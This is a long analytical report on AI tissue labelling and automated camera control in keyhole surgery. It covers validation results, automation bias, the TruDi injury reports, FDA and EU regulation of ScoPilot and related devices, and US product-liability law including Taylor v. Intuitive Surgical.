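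Marking unsafe tissue as safe is worse than missing part of a safe zone, which mainly makes the surgeon more cautious. The F1 score and sensitivity in the external test imply a precision of roughly 66% for the Go zone, so about a third of the area the software marked as safe lay outside the experts' Go zone. Some of that area may have been harmless tissue rather than part of the No-Go zone.

In 2024, Protserov and colleagues tested successor models. For one of them, *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* gives a Go-zone sensitivity of 82% and a precision of 48%. It found more of the safe tissue than GoNoGoNet had in the outside test, but over half of what it marked as safe fell outside the experts' zone. That is a poor trade-off, because a surgeon may read the mark as permission to cut.

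Researchers also ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons worked outside the Go zone more often in the operations with an injury, which suggests that the zones correspond at least partly to safe technique. But the movements that caused the injuries were spread across Go, No-Go and unmarked areas. Since the surgeons never saw the marks, the comparison cannot show whether the software would have prevented any injuries.

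### Tests in other hospitals and during live operations

Software often performs worse in hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Cosma and colleagues give figures for GoNoGoNet and for EndoDigest, which selects a short video clip showing whether the surgeon exposed the anatomy properly before cutting.

| Measure | Developers' own data | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GoNoGoNet, Go zone, F1 score | 0.70 | 0.58 |
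| GoNoGoNet, No-Go zone, F1 score | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| EndoDigest, clips adequate for judging the anatomy | 91% | 75% |

Part of the fall may come from initial tests that were too favourable. Consecutive video frames look almost alike, so training a network on one frame and testing it on the next can overstate its accuracy. One network scored an intersection over union of 0.96 when its developers split the images randomly between training and testing, but it missed large areas of anatomy on images from a private collection. Splitting the data by operation prevents near-identical frames from appearing in both sets.

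Performance does not always fall on external data. The stomach surgery network performed similarly on internal and external data, with an F1 score of 0.785 on the latter. This score combines results for boxes around instruments and organs, so it does not show that the software outlines delicate anatomy well.

The most relevant measure for live use is often the "critical view of safety". To achieve it, the surgeon clears tissue from the triangle, separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. A network trained on 700 videos assessed this view during 40 planned operations. It agreed with the surgeon in 33 of the 34 cases where the surgeon reported achieving the view and in all six where the surgeon did not. The reported specificity is therefore 100%, but with only six cases the true figure could be as low as about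 61%.

SurgSmart went further into routine use. After three hospitals introduced it, scores for the quality of the critical view improved, and 15 of 18 surgeons did better. The evaluation had no comparison group, so the surgeons may have improved because they knew someone was reviewing their videos. This was the only one of 39 systems and evaluations in Cosma and colleagues' review to reach surveillance after deployment. Another 24 had not gone beyond laboratory tests or the developers' own data, and none demonstrated fewer bile duct injuries.

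The biggest gap is in difficult operations. Developers often excluded cases where the gallbladder was inflamed, scarred or bleeding, which is when surgeons need help most. A network for identifying scar tissue, trained on 21 operations for acute inflammation, reached a Dice score of only 0.61, but that is probably a better guide to performance in hard operations than a score of 0.95 on clean images.

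### Experts draw different borders

All these scores compare software with surgeons' outlines, but surgeons draw those outlines differently. In one project, two annotators' outlines of the cystic duct and artery had an intersection over union of 70%. The software scored 65% against the reference outlines, close to the level of agreement between experts.

The 70% overlap score doesn't show how the two outlines differ. For a duct 4 mm wide, a sideways shift of only 0.7 mm would produce that score, and so would two outlines that match except that one stops 30% short. The shift would hardly matter to a surgeon, but the missing length could be where the duct joins the main one.

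Safe zones are even harder to verify because they are partly a convention. A dye or an X-ray can help confirm where a duct is, but no test can find the true edge of a Go zone. Surgeons also disagree about the critical view of safety, especially whether they have completely cleared the hepatocystic triangle.

When surgeons disagree about where a tissue's outline lies, developers often ask a senior surgeon to decide or take a majority vote. This gives the network one outline to learn but discards the experts' uncertainty. Cosma and colleagues suggest keeping it in the label. If two of three surgeons consider a pixel part of the duct, the training label could be 0.67 instead of 1. The software could then mark disputed areas differently from clear ones. However, if all three surgeons shared the same illusion, the label would still be wrong and show no uncertainty.

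### When most of the marks are wrong

Even software with high sensitivity and specificity can produce mostly wrong marks if the structure it looks for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that it checks 10,000 small locations for a duct that is present at 2% of them, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. It would correctly mark 190 of the 200 locations where the duct is present and wrongly mark 490 of the 9,800 where it is absent.

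| | Duct present | Duct absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Unmarked | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 marks are right, or about 28%. Of the unmarked locations, 10 of 9,320 hide the duct, or about one in 930. The general formula for the share of marks that are right is:

*precision* = *S p* / (*S p* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *p*))

*S* is sensitivity, *C* is specificity and *p* is the share of locations with the structure. Precision would rise to 66% if specificity rose to 99%, but would barely change if sensitivity rose to 99%.

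The ten missed locations may matter more than the 490 false marks. A false mark usually makes the surgeon stop and look again. Nothing prompts a second look at a missed location, and the surgeon may take the absence of a mark as a sign that it is safe to cut there. If the software marks safe tissue instead, false marks are the more dangerous error because they can lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place, while missed marks cause delay.

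Unmarked tissue in this example is safer than average. The chance of finding the duct there is about one-nineteenth of the chance across the whole picture, so a surgeon can reasonably feel somewhat reassured. If the surgeon heeds every mark, only 5% of the duct remains at risk. The software would then do more harm than good only if the surgeon became more than 20 times as likely to misread the duct in unmarked areas.

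That margin is too generous for two reasons. A surgeon who learns that 72% of the marks are wrong will start to ignore them, including some of the correct ones. The calculation also assumes that the surgeon and the software make independent mistakes, but inflammation can hide a duct from both. If the software misses exactly the stretches the surgeon would misread, it prevents no injuries and only makes the surgeon less careful.

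### How surgeons respond to labels

In one experiment on recorded operations, anatomy overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and assessors considered 70% of the changes safer. The benefit outweighed the harm, but about 8% of all answers changed without becoming safer, and some of those changes may reflect automation bias.

Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trained software on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" near the bile duct. In their randomised video-based pilot, the share of correct choices about where it was safe to cut rose from 58% to 90%, according to Cosma and colleagues. The effect is large, but people watching a video have no bleeding to control and no patient at risk.

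Neither result separates the benefit of correct labels from the harm of wrong ones. To measure automation bias directly, researchers would have to show some surgeons deliberately wrong overlays and compare how often they made the labelling error with how often surgeons who saw no overlay made the same error. Cosma and colleagues recommend that future live studies test how surgeons recover from deliberately chosen failures. It would be safer to run such tests on recordings or models first.

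Displaying the software's confidence might help, but the evidence is not yet conclusive. Cosma and colleagues favour showing uncertainty and hiding the output when the picture is poor, and they list surgeons' trust among the things researchers still need to measure. A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the marks shown with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration can fail in a hospital with different cameras or more inflamed gallbladders.

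A percentage beside each mark also doesn't help with the ten missed locations in the example, because they have no mark. Hiding the whole overlay when the view is too poor would help more, provided the surgeon understands that a missing overlay means "no information" and not "no duct". Cosma and colleagues also want surgeons to be able to hide the overlay themselves, and they advise against wording that implies permission to cut.

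Labels carry less risk when they are used after the operation, for coaching. A wrong label then wastes some time and may mislead the surgeon, but a coach can correct it before the next operation. In a randomised trial with 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals, coaching with AI support increased how often surgeons achieved the critical view of safety.

### The TruDi reports

The most serious allegations about AI guidance in the operating room concern TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters investigated TruDi in early 2026, and Tuoi Tre News republished the full article as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years.

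Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports allege that TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong position for the instruments. In one case fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

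Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon operated on them, in June 2022 and May 2023. One lawsuit alleges that the surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, and his lawyer declined to comment.

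Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any injury. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

The company's point about the reports is correct, but their yearly number rose roughly ninefold, which is enough to justify a proper investigation. As with the reports on surgical robots, this count does not give a failure rate, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. An investigation would need the number of operations with each software version.

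The AI's role is even less clear. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points. The injury reports mostly concern the position of instruments, which a navigation system generally works out by tracking them and aligning the scan with the patient. That process can fail even when no machine learning is involved. To attribute the injuries to the AI, investigators would have to show that the new software affected the displayed position, or that it labelled anatomy wrongly and the surgeon relied on the label. A judicial order keeps some of the relevant records from the public, and both cases were continuing when Reuters published its article.

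### How the camera affects the label

Tissue-labelling software works only with what the camera shows, so its results depend partly on the camera controller. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels from the earlier examples, a duct 4 mm wide covers 50 pixels at a distance of 80 mm and 25 pixels at 160 mm. Many networks shrink the image before analysing it. If a network reduces the image to a quarter of its width, the duct is about 12 pixels wide at 80 mm and 6 at 160 mm. A sideways error of 2 pixels in the shrunken image then gives an intersection over union of about 0.72 at 80 mm and 0.52 at 160 mm.

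Surgeons and software identify a duct partly by what it connects to, so a closer view is not always better. It may show the duct in detail but leave out the gallbladder. The angle also matters, because a 20 mm length of duct at 30 degrees to the line of sight appears only 10 mm long and may hide another duct behind it. Cosma and colleagues list an unfavourable camera perspective among the causes of misleading anatomy, along with inflammation, smoke and bleeding.

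Tissue-identification software has been trained mostly on video from cameras that people steered. An automated camera may also produce different views, and the software could do worse on them. For example, a human assistant might pull back before a cut, while a camera that follows the instrument stays close to its tip. Hospitals that combine the camera and the software would need tests of the two together.

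Current products largely keep tissue identification separate from camera control. ScoPilot, for example, follows instruments rather than tissue labels. Gu and colleagues' software, which predicts where the surgeon will work next, comes closer to using anatomy to steer the camera. A controller that used tissue labels could keep the bile duct in view during nearby dissection, which a camera that follows an instrument cannot do reliably.

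A camera that follows the software's labels could make a wrong label harder to detect. Suppose the software labels a band of scar tissue as the cystic duct. The camera centres the scar tissue, and the real duct moves out of view. The software can no longer find the real duct, and each new image resembles the last, so the wrong label stays steady and may carry high confidence. The surgeon sees a centred, clearly labelled structure and has little reason to doubt it.

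A view from another side provides more new information than repeated images from the same angle, which are not independent checks. The system could usefully suggest a second angle when the label is uncertain and let the surgeon decide whether to move the camera. Dye offers another check because it depends on where bile flows instead of what the tissue looks like. If the dye and the network both indicate that a structure is a duct, that is better evidence than a label that persists from one image to the next, although thick, inflamed tissue can make both unreliable.

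## What regulators require before and after sale

To sell an instrument-following camera in the United States, a company usually has to show the FDA that the camera is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. After sale, the company has to report injuries and malfunctions, control design changes, and apply again if a change is large enough. Moon Surgical has been through this process twice with ScoPilot. Its public files describe the kinds of evidence the FDA accepted for software that moves a camera inside a patient, but include few of the results.

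### How the 510(k) route works

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices mostly have to meet general rules, such as registration and truthful labelling. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls for their type. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove directly that the device is safe and effective.

Under the 510(k) route, the company instead argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

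A company compares its automated camera with another machine, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. The company therefore doesn't have to show that the camera is as good as a human assistant.

Maestro's recent clearances show how its legal status changed when Moon Surgical added ScoPilot:

| Clearance | Date | Version of Maestro | Class and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
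| K240598 | 3 June 2024 | Surgeon moves the arms by hand | Class I, operating tables and accessories |
| K242323 | 14 March 2025 | ScoPilot added | Class II, endoscopes and accessories |
| K250984 | 27 June 2025 | Wireless connection and a plan for later changes to ScoPilot | Class II, endoscopes and accessories |

In 2024, the FDA still regulated Maestro as an accessory to an operating table. The FDA moved it to Class II when it cleared the software that steers the laparoscope, although the clearance letter gives no reason for the change.

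### A broad intended use

The FDA (2025) cleared ScoPilot as another way to position a laparoscope, and Maestro's intended use remained "to hold and position laparoscopes and laparoscopic instruments during laparoscopic surgical procedures". This wording does not specify an operation or type of patient, or mention automatic movement.

The FDA has been more specific about robots that operate the instruments. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) describe how the agency stopped clearing new surgical robots as general tools and began clearing them for particular uses. They criticize this change because they think it treats a robot almost like a therapy with long-term results of its own.

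More recent decisions fit their description. According to Medtronic (2026), the FDA's November clearance of the Hugo robot for general surgery covers upper abdominal procedures, groin hernia repair and appendix removal. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* describes a much narrower permitted use. Surgeons may use MIRA, a miniature robot, to free the colon from surrounding tissue in adults who are at least five feet tall and weigh at least 100 pounds.

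A broader permission is reasonable for a robot that only holds instruments, since the surgeon does the cutting by hand, but it suits ScoPilot less well. Surgeons are allowed to use ScoPilot in any keyhole procedure, although a trained detector may perform worse in operations that differ from those in its training videos. The summary does not list the operations that Moon Surgical used for training or testing.

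### Two predicates for one product

Moon Surgical used two predicates: the earlier Maestro, which had the same arms, and AutoLap, which already followed instruments.

The company compared the products in a table and judged each row itself. It rated its machine-learned tip detector substantially equivalent to AutoLap's older computer-vision method because both products locate the tip in the video and move the laparoscope to follow it. That is a fair description of what they do, but a trained network can fail on different images than a hand-written program does, so the comparison can't replace tests of the network.

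The row on back-up fault response is weaker. The AutoLap entry is "No information", yet the verdict is "Substantially equivalent". Moon Surgical could rely on the earlier Maestro because both versions lock their brakes after a fault. But the earlier version did not have to handle a fault while the camera was moving by itself, so the evidence for that situation had to come from tests of ScoPilot.

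The summary also has a clerical inconsistency. The Maestro predicate is K240598 on the first page but K221410, an older number, in the comparison table. This probably didn't affect the decision, but it makes the chain of comparisons harder for outsiders to follow.

### The tests and the missing results

The March 2025 summary lists 25 kinds of verification test, which check whether a device meets its written specifications. Six are specific to ScoPilot and cover vision, motion, delay, response to faulty video, performance of the whole sequence, and an inspection of the instructions for use. Others check functions that matter when the camera is following, such as the emergency stop, collision detection and compatibility with electrical cutting instruments. Moon Surgical also did validation tests, which check whether a product suits its users and purpose.

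Moon Surgical developed the detector through K-fold tuning, in which developers divide the data into *K* parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. In the final test on separate videos, the company required the lower 95% confidence limits for average precision and average recall to meet its specification. Average recall is the share of instruments the detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser standards for a correct position.

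Using the lower confidence limit is good practice because it makes a target harder to meet with a small test. If a detector finds 180 of 200 instrument tips, or 90%, the lower limit is about 85%, so the detector would fail a target of 88%. If it finds 1,800 of 2,000, the lower limit is about 89% and it would pass. This calculation assumes that the tips are independent, so the limit would be too high for thousands of similar frames from a few operations.

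The public summary leaves out the numbers that a hospital would need to judge the results:

| Subject | What the summary gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding instruments | The detector met the specification on separate videos, which included unfamiliar brands | The specification, the scores and the number of videos |
| Delay | Moon Surgical tested it | The delay in milliseconds and the permitted maximum |
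| Camera movement | Moon Surgical tested it, and the software has safety limits | The speed limit and how closely the camera followed |
| Users | Human factors testing took place | The number of users, their tasks and their mistakes |
| Cadavers | Testing took place | The number of cadavers and how often the camera lost the instrument |
| Living patients | No clinical study | – |

Because of these gaps in the public summary, a hospital cannot check whether its surgeons work faster than the camera can follow. The gaps don't show that the FDA's review was weak, since reviewers see far more than the summary. Publishing the main test results would solve much of the problem without exposing how the software works.

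The human factors and cadaver tests may have shown whether surgeons got a useful view, but the summary does not describe them.

### What Moon Surgical may change without asking again

Developers regularly retrain neural networks, and a new 510(k) for each version would be slow. US law therefore allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of a clearance. If a later change follows the plan, the company doesn't need a new submission.

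The FDA authorised a PCCP for ScoPilot in June 2025 that covers two changes. Moon Surgical may retrain the detector on new data to recognise existing instrument types, including more brands of them, more accurately. It may also add cautery hooks as a new type.

For either change, Moon Surgical has to repeat the verification and validation it used for the existing instruments, with equivalent performance measures. It then sends users a release note and a new manual, and one of its employees installs the software. Maestro's wireless connection does not deliver the update, since the company describes it as being for sending out data. The visit gives the surgical team a clear time to learn what has changed.

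The company needs a new 510(k) if it departs from the plan in a way that makes a major change to the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed device without one would break the law. The next table applies these rules to some possible changes. Its last four answers are inferences from the plan's wording, not FDA decisions.

| Possible change | Covered by the plan? | New 510(k)? |
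|---|---|---|
| Better detection of existing instrument types | Yes | No, if it passes the agreed tests |
| More brands of an existing type | Yes | No, if it passes the agreed tests |
| Adding cautery hooks | Yes | No, if it passes the agreed tests |
| Adding another new type, such as a stapler | No | Probably |
| A higher speed limit for the camera | No | Probably |
| A view that changes with the phase of the operation | No | Almost certainly |
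| Steering the camera by tissue labels | No | Almost certainly |

Moon Surgical's June 2026 software update retrained ScoPilot on more instruments, which is the kind of change the plan allows. The update also added automated positioning of the platform, which the plan does not mention, so the company would have needed another basis for releasing that function.

The plan is relatively safe because it only allows the detector to recognise more instruments and doesn't change the camera's behaviour. But a better average can hide a worse result for one instrument. If a test contains 900 graspers and 100 hooks, and the detector finds 95% of the graspers but only 60% of the hooks, it has found 915 of 1,000 instruments. It would pass an overall target of 90%, but a surgeon who asked the camera to follow a hook would get much worse results. The summary should specify whether each type has to pass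 separately, but it doesn't.

Adding hooks may also affect more than detection. A hook produces smoke when it cuts, and the surgeon may move it differently from a grasper. Moon Surgical did no usability validation for the June 2025 clearance because it judged that the changes did not affect users or add risk. That was sensible for a wireless connection that sends out logs, but a new instrument for the camera to follow does affect users, so the tests for hooks should include surgeons dissecting with one.

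The surgical society SAGES calls the FDA's guidance on these plans an important step forward, but warns of confusion when one company makes the device and another develops its software. It may then be unclear who has to monitor performance and report harm. The problem is smaller with Maestro, because Moon Surgical holds the clearance for both the arms and ScoPilot. However, the system's software is built on an NVIDIA platform and its pictures come from a laparoscope camera that another company may have made, so a fault could arise where these products connect.

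### Duties after sale and technical standards

Clearance also brings continuing duties. The FDA's letters to Moon Surgical list the main ones: registering the company and its device, labeling the device with a unique identifier, reporting adverse events, and running a quality system. Under the quality system, the company has to review and approve every design change, including those that don't require a submission to the FDA. It also has to investigate defects and correct their causes.

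Neither letter requires a study of patients once the device is on sale, but the MIRA record includes collecting data after authorisation on device-related complications and how often surgeons switched to open surgery. A similar requirement for camera following could cover how often surgeons used and overrode it, and how often it lost track of the instrument.

Maestro may already collect some of this information. It stores event logs and continuous telemetry, and since June 2025 it has been able to send them to the cloud by 5G or Wi-Fi. The FDA summary does not specify whether the logs record when ScoPilot was on or which instrument it was following. If they do, Moon Surgical could calculate override rates without extra work by hospitals.

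Technical standards cover more basic hazards, such as electric shock and interference. According to the June 2025 summary, Maestro meets IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, and two related standards on usability and electromagnetic interference. Moon Surgical also tested whether the robot works properly near radio-frequency tag readers and other wireless devices. None of the standards in the summary is specific to surgical robots or automatic camera movement, so the company had to set its own targets for how well ScoPilot follows an instrument.

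### The FDA's draft guidance

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. Medmarc, which insures device companies, says in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that this appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, and a draft is not yet its final advice. Companies still tend to follow them, since ignoring them in a submission is likely to prompt questions.

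The draft is 50 pages long, as Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports. It covers non-clinical and clinical testing, including visualisation, delay, system stability, the control of instrument motion and position, software, cybersecurity, labelling and training. Several of these topics bear directly on an automated camera:

- **Visualisation.** Tests should show whether important tissue stays in the frame, as well as whether the picture is sharp.
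- **Delay.** Tests have to cover both the delay of the picture on the screen and the camera's delay in responding to the instrument.
- **Motion control.** Accuracy tests of the arm have to be separate from tests of target selection.
- **Labelling and training.** Surgeons need to know which instruments the software recognises, what happens when it loses one, and whether following resumes after an override.

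These points are applications of the draft's topics to camera control, not FDA recommendations.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency hopes to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year. An earlier list, reported by MedTech Dive, included what appears to be the same document among those the agency would finalise only if resources allowed. The list also included guidance on human factors information, which would help in judging how surgeons start and override a camera.

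### Does camera following count as autonomous?

According to Medmarc, the draft covers systems under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robotic systems and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the room, although the FDA considers some of the draft's recommendations relevant to these systems too. A camera that follows instruments partly fits both the supervised and autonomous categories, because it moves without a command for each movement, but a surgeon switches it on, watches the result and can take over.

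There are good reasons to place it on the supervised side, at least when it is part of a console-operated robot such as Senhance. The draft covers supervision as well as direct control, and the surgeon supervises the camera by watching its picture. The exclusion applies to autonomous systems, and a single camera function would not normally make a robot autonomous if the surgeon still controls its instruments. In the clearance file, Moon Surgical also describes AutoLap, which can follow an instrument automatically, as moving "under the direct control of surgeon".

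The opposing argument is that a surgeon who misses a slow drift in the view is not really supervising the camera, and that a movement the surgeon did not request is hardly under direct control. A system that changes the view with the phase of the operation would be much closer to those that the FDA has set aside for separate discussion.

Maestro has no console, so it may fall outside the draft whether or not ScoPilot counts as autonomous. Medmarc describes the devices in the draft as teleoperated, and FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* lists a console among the usual parts of a robotically assisted surgical device. It calls such a device "not actually a robot" because the device needs direct human control.

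The best reading is that software following a chosen instrument counts as a supervised system, while software that chooses the target or the type of view needs the additional scrutiny planned for autonomous systems. Companies would be wise to follow the draft's recommendations on delay, motion and training in either case.

A scale would probably work better than a single boundary. An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI proposes ranking each function by how much it does and how serious the result of an error could be, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It distinguishes continuous supervision by a clinician from fully autonomous action. On such a scale, a tissue label would rank low for activity but potentially high for consequences, because a wrong label could lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place.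 Instrument following would rank higher for activity.

The paper is not guidance, and ScoPilot does not appear to use generative AI, but the paper's idea of shadow deployment would suit cameras well. In a shadow deployment, software runs during real care without affecting it. A camera controller could calculate each movement during an operation while a person held the laparoscope, and researchers could then compare the calculated movements with the person's. This would reveal many bad choices of view without exposing patients to them, but it would not show how surgeons react when the controller moves the camera.

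### Comments from industry and patient groups

On 23 November 2026, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device manufacturers, sent the FDA comments on its guidance for robotic surgery devices. The association wants the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service's headline for the letter. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups also want limits on the cybersecurity requirements, closer agreement with other FDA guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation.

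A risk-based approach makes sense for camera control, because a motorised holder that moves only when pushed should not need the same evidence as software that selects the view. But companies could underestimate the risk if they consider only what the camera touches and overlook what a surgeon might do because of a misleading picture.

Regulators could reasonably ask for less cybersecurity work on a camera holder with no network connection, but the case for this is weaker for a connected robot. Even if Maestro sends out only logs, an attacker who reached the software that controls the arm could put a patient at risk.

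Clear advice on simulation would especially help developers of automated cameras. They can use a simulator to repeat rare failures, such as an instrument disappearing behind tissue, thousands of times. Animal tests add bleeding, smoke and breathing, which simulators often reproduce poorly, so the guidance should explain when a company needs both kinds of test.

### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on robotic devices with autonomous or remote capabilities. It invites manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and the general public to attend in person or online (*Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026). The FDA says it wants to learn about users' experience and exchange ideas on how to evaluate benefits and risks.

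Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the planned topics. Agreed terms would be especially useful for camera control, where labels are inconsistent. The agency may well focus more on devices that do far more than move a camera. In August 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced grants of up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes.

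Under an executive order from September 2026, US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they previously wrote "artificial intelligence" or "AI". An "SI-enabled device" on an FDA page may therefore be ordinary software, such as a neural network that finds instrument tips.

### The European Union

Automatic following on Maestro reached Europe before the United States. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of the 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that the device meets the regulation's own safety and performance requirements and support this with a clinical evaluation. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) checks the evidence before sale. The manufacturer then has to keep collecting evidence while the device is in use.

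This process is less public than the American one. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, and a camera holder would normally be neither.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. Software that steers a laparoscope would probably qualify. Its provider would have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs and design the system for human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to recognise automation bias, override the system and stop it. These duties address the main weaknesses of automated cameras more directly than general electrical safety standards do.

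The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, a group that includes medical devices under the Act's 2024 text. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main European control on cameras that follow instruments.

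## Who answers for harm

FDA clearance or European certification lets a company sell an automated camera but does not determine who pays if the camera contributes to an injury. The patient usually has to bring a claim and prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective. Small differences in the facts can change which claim succeeds, so this section follows one hypothetical case.

### An invented case

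A surgeon is removing a gallbladder with hand-held instruments while a motorised arm holds the laparoscope. The surgeon asks the camera to follow the scissors in the right hand. When the two instruments cross, the software starts following the grasper in the left hand instead, and the scissors leave the picture. Four seconds later the surgeon's right hand drifts, and the blades cut an artery. Pressing a pedal at any point in those four seconds would have stopped the camera. The patient bleeds heavily, and the team must switch to open surgery.

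### What the patient has to prove in the United States

Claims against the surgeon and the hospital are usually for negligence. The patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Claims against the manufacturer are usually for product liability and concern the product's design, warnings or manufacture. Details vary by state.

| Claim | What the patient has to show | Possible argument in the invented case |
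|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, standard of care | A competent surgeon would have acted differently | The surgeon moved scissors that were out of view |
| Hospital, training | The hospital let someone use the camera without adequate preparation | Nobody taught the surgeon how to spot a wrong target |
| Hospital, maintenance | The hospital neglected the equipment | A failing video cable degraded the images that the tracker used |
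| Hospital, purchase | The hospital chose or introduced the product carelessly | Nobody checked that the software recognised the hospital's scissors |
| Manufacturer, design | The design was unreasonably dangerous | The camera could change targets without alerting the surgeon |
| Manufacturer, warning | The warnings were inadequate | The manual did not mention that crossed instruments confuse the tracker |
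| Manufacturer, manufacture | This unit differed from the intended design | A faulty installation damaged the software |

The patient's lawyer would probably start with the pedal, but a better argument against the surgeon is that, whatever the camera did, the surgeon was holding scissors that were no longer visible. The defence would reply that the picture stayed sharp and steady, that nothing showed the software had changed targets, and that four seconds is a short time. Expert witnesses would then disagree about what a competent surgeon would have noticed.

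A manufacturing defect is unlikely, since every sound copy of the software should make the same mistake on the same images. A design defect claim is more promising. In many states the patient must show that a safer design was feasible, and could point to Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point. The manufacturer could answer that Medtronic's software is very recent and runs on a different robot.

FDA clearance would not usually block these claims. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, partly because 510(k) review focuses more on equivalence than on safety. In 2008, the court gave much stronger protection to devices with full premarket approval, but ScoPilot and AutoLap were both cleared through 510(k).

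### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The duty to warn hospitals as well as doctors comes from *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, a Washington State case about a da Vinci robot. Owens (2017) wrote the state supreme court's majority opinion.

In September 2008, Scott Bildsten used a surgical robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. Intuitive also warned that the patient had to be tilted steeply head-down, but Bildsten decided against this because of Taylor's weight.

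During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. He became incontinent, could no longer walk without help, and died about four years later. His side settled with Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice and the hospital, so Intuitive was the only defendant left at trial. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

The supreme court set that verdict aside and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. Owens accepted the rule for patients but not for hospitals. Doctors pass warnings on to their patients but have no such role towards a hospital that buys a robot and decides who may use it.

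With better information, Harrison might have set a stricter rule for approving surgeons. It approved them after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual just as its pilots do.

The court also held that strict liability applies to the warnings, so the jury must decide whether they were adequate, not whether Intuitive took reasonable care in writing them. The law makes an exception for useful products that nobody can make completely safe, such as some vaccines, but Owens held that a manufacturer must give adequate warnings to qualify.

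Intuitive kept one important defence, because Owens approved of letting the jury consider whether Bildsten's own negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that ends the manufacturer's responsibility for the injury. This defence would be harder in the invented case. Bildsten went against three specific warnings and had time to think about them beforehand, whereas a surgeon who overlooks a wrong target for four seconds makes a mistake that a camera manufacturer ought to expect.

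Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital and that strict liability applied. But she argued that only the hospital could sue over Intuitive's failure to warn it, and that Taylor's side had already settled its claim about how the hospital approved surgeons. Her objection has some merit, but her approach would make the duty almost useless to patients, because a hospital that has suffered little loss has little reason to sue.

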